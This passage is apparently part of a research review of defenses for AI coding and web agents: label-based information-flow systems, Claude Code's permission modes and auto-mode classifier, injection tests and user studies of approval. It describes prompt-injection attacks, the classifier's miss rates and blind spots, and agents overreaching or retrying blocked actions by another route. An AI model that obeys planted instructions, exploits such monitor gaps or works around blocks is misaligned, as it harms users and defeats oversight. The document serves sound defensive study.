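| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% |
| Prudentia | 16.4 | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

Labels alone reduced human approvals by a third without changing which tasks the agent completed. FIDES reduced them further because it kept untrusted text out of the context.

These savings are modest per task. AgentDojo has 97 tasks, so the basic agent asked about 0.8 times per completed task and Prudentia about 0.24 times. Prudentia led the basic agent by 35 percentage points with no approvals, but by only 12 points when the user would approve one action per task. Users who don't mind approving an occasional action therefore gain much less from Prudentia than those who want to leave the agent alone.

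With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with 19.2 approvals, and FIDES completed 75.7% with 36.8. Prudentia nearly halved the approvals, and its completion rate was 2.5 percentage points lower, a difference smaller than the typical variation between runs.

The same experiments also allow the older comparison between a defended agent that gets no human help and an undefended agent that never waits for an answer.

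| Model | Undefended, all actions allowed | FIDES, no approvals | Prudentia, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia lost no task success, even in the comparison that Kolluri and colleagues consider unfair. GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES, probably because Prudentia relies on the model to plan around the policies and GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. The GPT-5 result is the best evidence so far that stronger models can reduce the loss from a strict defense. However, it comes from AgentDojo, where few tasks need replanning, and CaMeL's score on AgentDyn stayed at zero even with newer models.

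With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost 4 to 6 cents per task, compared with about 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with labels. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce this cost.

### Browser tasks in WASP

WASP is a benchmark that tests web-browsing agents in 84 cases on simulated copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and Reddit, a discussion site. The user asks the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, and an attacker has planted instructions in the text of a post or project issue. Prudentia treated all text written by site visitors as untrusted and hid it in variables, but it trusted the site's own buttons and text boxes.

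| | Basic agent | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, GitLab | 14.6–29.2% | 0% |
| Attack success, Reddit | 36.1–61.1% | 0% |
| Approvals per task, GitLab | 2.9–3.7 | 0 |
| Approvals per task, Reddit | 1.0–1.7 | 0 |
| Task success, GitLab | 62.5–72.9% | 72.9–85.4% |
| Task success, Reddit | 25.0–47.2% | 50.0–63.9% |

The ranges cover four models. Attack success here includes any case in which the planted text diverted the agent, even if the attacker didn't achieve their goal. Prudentia completed more tasks than the basic agent in seven of the eight combinations of model and site and tied in the eighth. It did better because the planted text never reached the model to confuse it.

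WASP suits this defense unusually well because an agent can upvote a post without reading it, so Prudentia never had to open a variable. If a user asked for a reply to the most helpful comment, the agent would have to read the comments first, and its reply would then need an approval or an endorsement.

### Users who have stopped answering requests

Kolluri and colleagues' argument depends on what the agent would do without the defense. If it would ask a person for approval, labels save that person work. If it would act without asking, as Claude Code does in its bypass mode, there are no approval requests to remove, so the defense can only add requests or failed tasks.

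*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) measured both situations. FlowSh, which comes mostly from the same Microsoft group, applies labels to shell commands. It runs each command in isolation rather than trying to predict what the command will do. It records which files and websites the command reads, and holds back any file changes until it has checked the labels. It checks network requests before they leave, because sent data can't be taken back.

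Kim and colleagues tested FlowSh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and software tasks, such as answering questions from email and comparing a private project with published work. They compared it with three sandboxes, which restrict the files and websites a command can reach. The lax one allows everything, the standard one resembles Claude Code's settings, and the strict one blocks most access.

| Defense | Completed, with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Completed, nobody to ask | Attack success, nobody to ask |
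|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| FlowSh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

With FlowSh, a user who answers every request is interrupted about once per task instead of nearly seven times, but task success falls by 8 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, approvals fell even more, from 9.7 to 0.4 per completed task, and task success fell from 77.5% to 67.8%.

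For users who already let the agent run unattended, however, moving from the lax sandbox to FlowSh lowers task success by 35 points on the office and software tasks and by 16 points on Terminal-Bench. In return they get protection that they may not notice until an attack happens. The value of that protection is hard to judge from these figures, because Kim and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the attacker takes full control of the model as soon as it reads the planted text. Current models resist most such text. Under the same assumption, the standard sandbox stopped all but 3 of 39 attacks, and its task success was 18 points higher than that of FlowSh running unattended.

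FlowSh's losses were concentrated in tasks that combined untrusted data with confidential data. With nobody to ask for approval, it completed only 6 of those 27 runs, but it completed all 18 that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and the user's private files routinely combines untrusted and confidential data, so its users would lose the most. Users of a coding agent that works mainly on their own files would lose much less.

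### Whether people and labels get it right

AgentDojo's approval counts are based on a user who approves every harmless request, and Prudentia's security depends on the user refusing every harmful one. Kim and colleagues likewise used an "ideal approver", which denied every call that the attacker's text had influenced and approved the rest. If approval fatigue leads real users to allow harmful requests, the basic agent offers less protection than it does in the comparison, and so does any defense that relies on the user to decide hard cases.

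Fewer requests might make people more likely to read the one that contains an attack, because they would not have clicked through a series of harmless ones first. In 39 of the 45 FlowSh runs in which planted text reached the model, the first request the user would have seen was the attack itself. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether fewer requests help people pay attention, and they write that nobody has yet verified whether the extra information in FlowSh's requests improves people's decisions.

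Approval also gives the user a chance to catch the model's own mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder. The trusted-action policy would allow that deletion because no untrusted data influenced it. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels can replace approval only as a security measure. A deployer who also relies on approvals to catch the model's mistakes would have to keep many of them, so the reduction in approvals would be smaller than the figures suggest.

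The labels can be wrong. FlowSh's test settings treated software from package repositories as trusted, so a poisoned package would have passed as safe. When Microsoft added FIDES to its toolkit for building agents, its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warned that the software would treat data from unlabeled tools as trusted and public. Under the safer default in Microsoft's later documentation, such data counts as untrusted but still public. If a developer forgets to label a source of private data, the software therefore won't stop an agent from sending that data out.

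Correct labels can still be lost as data moves through a program. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found this gap in CaMeL. When a secret determines whether a program changes a value, CaMeL labels the value secret only if the change happens, so an unchanged value can reveal something about the secret. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich and removes the mark only if the customer's secret balance is low. If the balance is high, the mark keeps its public label, and the program can email it to anyone. FIDES also has gaps, which its designers accepted to keep it usable. For example, it doesn't track a secret that affects only which step the agent takes next.

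Garby and colleagues wrote a programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that labels follow the data through every program. Their agent completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's task success. Of 1,296 attacks on their agent, 2 succeeded.

### Labels in Microsoft and GitHub products

Developers could use such labels in several products by late 2026, but mostly as experiments that they had to turn on:

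- **Microsoft Agent Framework**, a toolkit for building agents, has included FIDES since May 2026. The feature is experimental and opt-in. A developer can have it block forbidden actions, ask the user, or only record what it would have blocked.
- **GitHub Copilot CLI** has an experimental setting that enforces labels for some of GitHub's own tools, but not for tools from other companies.
- **GitHub's MCP server**, which connects agents to GitHub, attaches labels to its results if the developer requests them.

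Microsoft advises developers to leave FIDES out of a prototype if labeling would slow them down, and to add it later. That is reasonable, but it makes protection a separate task that a busy team can postpone.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on routine jobs such as sorting bug reports, comes closest to having labels on by default. GitHub (2026) opened it as a public preview in June. It uses integrity labels to decide what the agent may read. In a public repository, the agent by default sees only material that an owner, member or collaborator of the project has posted or approved. The software removes everything else before the model runs, so no one has to answer a request about it.

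With the default setting, an agent that sorts bug reports would never see those from ordinary outside users, which make up a large part of the reports the project needs sorted. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* suggests a lower threshold for such jobs, which admits regular contributors but still excludes anonymous newcomers. A maintainer can also endorse a single report by adding a label or, if the project has enabled the option, a thumbs-up. This takes the same kind of human judgment as Prudentia's endorsement, but it fits into work that maintainers already do and doesn't interrupt the agent.

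The protection is partial. GitHub Next, the company's research group, says the product tracks secrecy labels but doesn't yet enforce them, so the labels can't stop an agent from copying private material into a public place. According to GitHub's documentation, private repositories get no filter by default, and a workflow's author can lower the threshold to "none" in any repository. The author makes that choice for everyone whose code the agent handles.

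## Claude Code: from approving every action to automatic checks

GitHub's filters spare maintainers approval requests by hiding risky material from the agent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by contrast, at first asked a person to approve almost every action. Many users found ways to stop the requests, and during 2026 Anthropic replaced them in most sessions with an automatic check. Anthropic also published usage data, which shows how people responded to a defense in their daily work.

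### One request per change

Under the original rule, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file or ran a command. If it fixed a bug by editing three files, running the tests, installing a missing package and running the tests again, the user had to approve six requests. Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that users couldn't start a large task under this rule and walk away.

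Claude Code now has six modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Read and edit files, and run common file commands |
| Plan | Read files and explore, but make no edits until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Everything, unless an automatic check blocks it |
| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance; the software refuses the rest |
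| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Manual mode is the original rule. Its name was "default" until July 2026, when Anthropic renamed it.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to work alongside these modes. The user decides which folders and network addresses the agent's commands can reach, and commands within those limits need no approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why both limits are necessary. An agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, and an agent with access to every file could escape the sandbox and then reach the network. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

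The sandbox is the closest thing in Claude Code to a guarantee-based defense, because the operating system enforces the limits whatever the model does. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

A user turns on bypass mode with a single option, called "dangerously skip permissions". The first time, the user sees a warning and is asked to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does. Later sessions don't show the warning. Anthropic tells people to use this mode only in isolated environments where the agent can't damage the host computer. An administrator can block the mode for a whole organization.

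Even bypass mode prompts the user before certain deletions, such as erasing the user's home directory. If nobody answers within two minutes, the software blocks the deletion so that an unattended agent can continue with other work. Anthropic has since added a setting, whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions", that removes this prompt too.

### How users escaped the prompts

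Users approved 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans the agent presented, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many people click without reading.

The contrast shows that users don't approve everything, but it is weak evidence of carelessness. A plan sets the direction for a whole piece of work, and a user may reject it just because they would build the feature differently. A single command within an agreed task is probably harmless and gives them much less to disagree with.

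The settings users chose are better evidence, because users had to change them themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python. A Python script can delete files or send data anywhere, so the second kind of rule permits almost as much as the first. If both figures are shares of all command-line users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the protection.

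62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% combines two different choices, and it includes people who made either choice only once as well as people who do so every day. Some bypass sessions probably ran in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable. The figures therefore don't show how many people exposed their own computers.

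People seem to become more permissive with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and in a larger share as they gained experience. They may have learned to trust the agent or lost patience with the prompts. Users who dislike granting access may also have stopped using the product.

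*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, hated approving permission prompts, but the company considered bypass mode too dangerous to permit. One engineer began building a compromise in which a small model would approve routine actions, about 90% of the total, and send sensitive ones to a person over Slack. He stopped when Anthropic released something similar.

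### A second model reviews the agent's actions

Anthropic released auto mode as an opt-in preview in March 2026. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On September 28 Anthropic extended the default to terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and cloud provider (Anthropic, 2026). People who had already chosen another default kept it, though many got a one-time offer to switch. Sessions still start in manual mode for organizations that use Claude Code's settings for US health-privacy law.

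Auto mode handles an action in several steps:

1. Fixed rules allow the simplest actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. The user can review and undo such edits later with version control.
2. Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is a second language model. Its first stage gives a one-word answer, block or allow, and has instructions to block when in doubt.
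3. If the first stage says to block, the second stage looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
4. If the second stage also says to block, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach.

The classifier blocks actions that are destructive, send private data out, or go beyond the user's request. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and the classifier stopped the agent when it tried to use a role with full administrative control over the account.

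As originally designed, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also left out tool outputs, because they can contain planted instructions. For example, if a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to a website, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for this. One drawback is that when the agent cancels a job the user hasn't named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or guessed it.

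The agent still reads the planted text, so a separate filter scans incoming content and adds a warning when something looks like an attack.

When auto mode starts, it suspends the broad standing rules that many users had written, because those rules would let commands skip the classifier. This restores some of the protection that users had turned off with such rules.

Auto mode is a probabilistic defense, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that it "does not guarantee safety". If a user tells the agent not to push code to a shared server, the classifier treats that instruction as a reason to block a push. But the instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. For a firm limit, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks matching commands in every mode, including bypass mode.

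### What the error rates mean over 500 actions

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

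The second stage prevents most of the wrongful blocks, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose a long task sends 500 actions to the classifier, and 6 of them overreach. The first stage alone would block about 42 of the 494 harmless actions and probably miss at most one of the dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier would block about 2 harmless actions and miss about 1 dangerous one. In manual mode, the user would face up to 500 approval requests, which would take about 42 minutes at five seconds each.

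Two wrongful blocks would still be a serious problem if each one ended the task. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 0.4%, a task with 500 harmless actions would avoid a wrongful block about 13% of the time (0.996^500), so roughly seven in eight such tasks would fail. The Trident team applied a similar rule to CaMeL on AgentDojo, where a refusal ended the run.

When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually has to make one more attempt. If the classifier rejects a command that deletes a whole folder, for example, the agent can delete just the three files it no longer needs. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one.

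An agent that retries after a block may find another route that is equally harmful but less obvious. The software instructs the agent not to work around a block, and the limits on repeated blocks restrict how often it can try.

The 17% miss rate represents about nine of the 52 actions, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

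In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the history of those changes on the server. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every attempt did more harm than good. It considered auto mode a large improvement for people who had been using bypass mode, but arguably worse for people who had carefully reviewed every action.

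### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic commissioned a study to find out how many people review permission prompts carefully. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran even if the tester approved it.

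The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, so adding human approval to every command would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

People also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have read less carefully from the start.

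The testers were paid to work on a practice project, so they had less reason to read each command than a developer whose customer database is at stake. But they also knew they were being watched, which may have made them more careful than usual. Real developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as these testers did to match the classifier, so the setting is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

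The study also measured only whether reviewers refused dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Because Anthropic's figure for wrongful blocks comes from a different test with its own employees, the two results don't show how people and the classifier would compare on the same mix of harmless and dangerous commands.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm as severe as deleting rows from a live database, where the user had not explicitly asked for the action, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

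These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs overall. They also don't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose whether to turn it on. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for severe harm, and auto mode will look safer than it is.

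### The July 2026 injection test

The tester study covered dangerous commands in general. Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, against prompt injection, using the versions available on July 17, 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have stolen data, committed fraud or tricked someone into giving up a password.

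| Agent and mode | Model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.205, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code 2.1.205, bypass mode | Anthropic's latest models, average | 0.09% |
| Codex 0.144.5, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex 0.144.5, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Codex's equivalent of auto mode is Auto-review, and its equivalent of bypass mode is Full Access. Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so the zero result is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

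Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode, so the test lacked the kind of attack that Nasr and colleagues used to break other defenses. The test also replaced both companies' browser tools with a common one, which left out some of the companies' safeguards. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of all three Claude models.

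Another outside company, Apollo Research, tested the classifier with artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

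Tests that Anthropic did not commission were less favorable:

- Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to manage servers and software. Auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of them took the form of file edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check.
- Gridinsoft's *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a successful attack on Opus 5 in auto mode in August, in a laboratory test of five runs.
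- *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives two examples in which auto mode allowed a command that the user had requested but that also had a hidden destructive effect.

None of these gives a typical failure rate, because the researchers chose cases they expected to be difficult. But they show that the zero in the July test doesn't mean auto mode is immune to attack.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result, and he doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack that arrived as an ordinary instruction to install a software package. He would rather deny the agent access to data and tools that could cause harm, which is closer to a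 guarantee-based defense.

### What adopters gained

Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, according to Vorwerck. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more sets of code changes for review.

The second figure probably overstates the benefit. People who adopted auto mode early may have been heavier users who would have produced more anyway. An agent that produces more changes may also give colleagues more poor ones to review. A fair comparison would assign auto mode to some users at random and count the changes their teams accepted.

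At Gusto, about 10% of one team's sessions included at least one block, which the team took as evidence that the classifier was useful without being disruptive. The figure suggests that most sessions ran without any loss the user would notice, but it can't show how many of the blocks were justified. If each session sent about 25 actions to the classifier, a 0.4% chance of wrongly blocking each one would by itself produce a block in nearly 10% of sessions.

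Some users and companies added restrictions of their own. Nuro's engineers ban the most dangerous commands. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, but a manager there set it not to approve messages to other people because he didn't want the agent writing to anyone on his behalf.

### Interruptions and failed tasks

Claude Code's history is strong evidence that many users won't tolerate frequent interruptions. Users could keep the approval prompts, narrow them or remove them, and a large share removed most of them. But those prompts covered nearly every action. The engineers who return to manual checks for live systems, and the manager who wants to approve messages, accept interruptions when the stakes are high. Users might respond very differently to a defense that prompts them once a day than to one that prompts them six times during a bug fix.

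The case provides much less evidence about whether users will accept failed tasks, because they never had to accept a drop in task success anywhere near as large as the one CaMeL caused on AgentDojo. Auto mode replaced the approval prompts with a probabilistic check, and Anthropic designed it so that a block seldom ends a task. If a user's work does get stuck, they can approve the action or change modes.

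The sandbox could have been a better test, because its limits can make a command fail. But by default, the agent can ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, which turns the failure into another approval request. A strict setting removes this option, and "don't ask" mode blocks everything the user hasn't approved in advance. Figures on how many users choose either one and how many later turn it off would show whether users tolerate failed tasks, but Anthropic's published usage data covers only prompts, standing rules and bypass mode.

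Anthropic made the classifier the default, even though its sandbox had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The classifier works without configuration, whereas the sandbox requires users to list what the agent may reach and update the list as their work changes. Anthropic evidently expected more people to accept a check that sometimes misses an attack than a limit they had to maintain.

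### Other coding agents

Anthropic's competitors don't appear to have published comparable usage data, so it is unclear whether their users behave the same way. Their products differ in how often they require approval. Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026) explains that Codex runs in a sandbox with limited network access by default and requires approval only when an action would cross those limits. Cline, another coding agent, lets users choose which categories of action need approval.

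Codex is the most useful comparison because it began with a sandbox, while Claude Code began with approval prompts. If OpenAI published the share of Codex sessions that run in Full Access mode, it would show how often users turn off a sandbox that is already configured. A share well below the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode would suggest that people object mainly to the prompts, while a similar share would suggest that they also object to the limits, although the two products may attract different users.

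## Experiments with people who supervise an agent's permissions

Claude Code's usage data shows which settings people chose, but people who chose different settings probably differed to begin with. Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning the settings. Researchers ran several such experiments in 2026, mostly with simulated work. Other researchers asked developers how they decide what an agent may do.

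### A simulated day with 18 actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 US residents who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases, with no attacker involved. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

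Yan compared three ways to control the assistant:

- **Per-action approval.** The participant allowed or refused every action.
- **Automatic review.** A language model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreach actions.
- **Own rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

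| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, participants' own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the difference from per-action approval remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

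Yan recruited extra people for the own-rules group after random assignment had ended, which could have biased the comparison. But among the people recruited before that, the gap between the own-rules and per-action approval groups was larger, at 25.0 points.

The model in this test never refused anything itself, so the automatic-review result doesn't show how well a model can block overreach. Approving a request wasn't always a mistake. Of the 109 people asked, 98 let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, and many of them may have welcomed the call. It is harder to see why 17 of the 23 people asked in the own-rules group let the assistant read their private messages.

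### Rules that postponed the decision

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. The other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

People who set their own rules approved 3.8 overreach actions each, compared with 2.8 under per-action approval, even though they saw fewer requests. The reason isn't clear from Yan's data, but people who had already set rules may have felt protected and looked less closely. Participants reported a similarly high sense of control under all three designs, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how much overreach they stopped.

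Only 16 rules were "never". They blocked 31 overreach actions and 11 actions that the tasks required. Ten of these rules covered private information, and they blocked 20 overreach actions and no required ones. The other six blocked 11 of each, so participants had good reason to avoid "never" outside private information. For private information, "never" would have blocked no required actions, yet 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance that no task would require the assistant to look at it.

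People also sometimes changed their minds when a real request appeared. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later received a request for the matching overreach action because their rule was "ask". Participants approved 24 of these requests. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have wanted to get on with the day.

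The session took about 11 minutes, and nobody's own money or messages were at risk. A person who had lost money to an agent might write stricter rules.

### Permissions with a boundary

Yan's categories were broad, so one rule on spending had to cover both the airport ride and the lounge pass. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a research system that offers narrower rules when the agent asks for permission. For example, an agent might ask to search a sales folder for prices. Many products offer only "allow once" or "always allow", and "always allow" would also let the agent search the user's entire home folder later. ConLeash lets the user permit all searches within the sales folder, and asks again if the agent tries to go outside that folder.

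A language model first describes each tool call by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call changes. The system then uses fixed rules to compare that description with what the user has already allowed. Users can also write limits in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending outsiders any file that isn't in a project folder. The system turns these limits into rules that later approvals can't override.

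Li, Khabra and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people, each of whom did three tasks with it and three with ordinary approval requests. Participants chose a reusable permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary requests. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of tool calls without a new approval request because an earlier permission covered them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

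This suggests that people will commit to a rule if it is narrow and they can see what it covers. But nearly all of the extra commitment was to rules that let the agent proceed. All 16 participants also wrote firm limits, 48 in total, because three further tasks required it, so the trial doesn't show how many people would write a limit unprompted, or keep one after it blocked work they wanted done.

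The trial also had only 16 participants, and ConLeash's developers ran it. Thirteen participants said that in their own work they used "always allow" just to dismiss requests, but they seldom chose it during the test with ordinary requests. They were probably more careful than usual because they knew they were in a study.

ConLeash might also interrupt people more than they expect. Its developers replayed 50 real coding sessions and found 291 occasions when the agent went beyond what the user had allowed. ConLeash detected 278 of these, or five to six per session. Claude Code's auto mode stopped only 6, because it checks for dangerous actions and doesn't track what the user allowed earlier. Most of the other 285 were probably harmless, so users who chose auto mode to avoid interruptions might not welcome the extra requests.

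### What developers watch closely

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default.

Developers paid more attention when an action could do damage or surprised them. In the survey, 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. They paid less attention as requests became familiar or a deadline approached. One interviewee with three hours to deliver work would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked.

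They also described limits that sound absolute. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% ruled out email or other personal information, 56% ruled out full administrative control of the computer, and 23% ruled out deletion entirely.

Like some of Yan's participants, developers may not keep to these limits when a real request appears. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), based on interviews and observations with 12 people, reports that users often did not notice their own lapses in oversight. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online forums, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

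The survey gives some evidence that developers would accept limits in return for fewer interruptions. About 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permissions when the agent ran in an isolated environment, and 56% wanted finer controls over what it could do or access. One respondent wanted to restrict agents to selected folders and tools so that the agents wouldn't need constant attention. But the survey had no question about what respondents would do if those restrictions made the agent fail.

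Current products seldom offer such controls. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent permission requests and an automatic reviewer they can barely see or adjust. In one test, they set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and the chatbot still created an email draft without asking. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". Only 6 of the 21 research systems they reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. People who are unsure about a rule have less reason to try it if they can't undo it.

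### How well people judge requests

Approval protects users only if they can recognize a dangerous request. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzes an online game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats.

The players probably did better than people do at work, because they chose to take part, they knew they were looking for threats, and about a third of the commands they saw contained one. Anthropic's paid testers, who saw only one dangerous command per session, missed it 86% of the time.

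Players also blocked a lot of legitimate work. They refused a command to clear old build files 45% of the time and a command to use a company's internal software registry 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Wrongful refusals by human supervisors can reduce an agent's task success, just as an automatic defense does.

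The most commonly missed threat was a command to run a project's "analyze" script, which 64.7% of players approved. The script sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script's contents in a log just above the request, but most players either didn't read the log or didn't recognize the danger.

Better permission requests can help, but they take more of the user's time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file it built from raw invoices. An ordinary request doesn't show the problem, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file's name looks harmless. The improved request includes the user's original restriction and the source of the file's contents.

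Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four types of request. The table compares the simplest with the most detailed.

| | Short description | Restriction and history explained |
|---|---|---|
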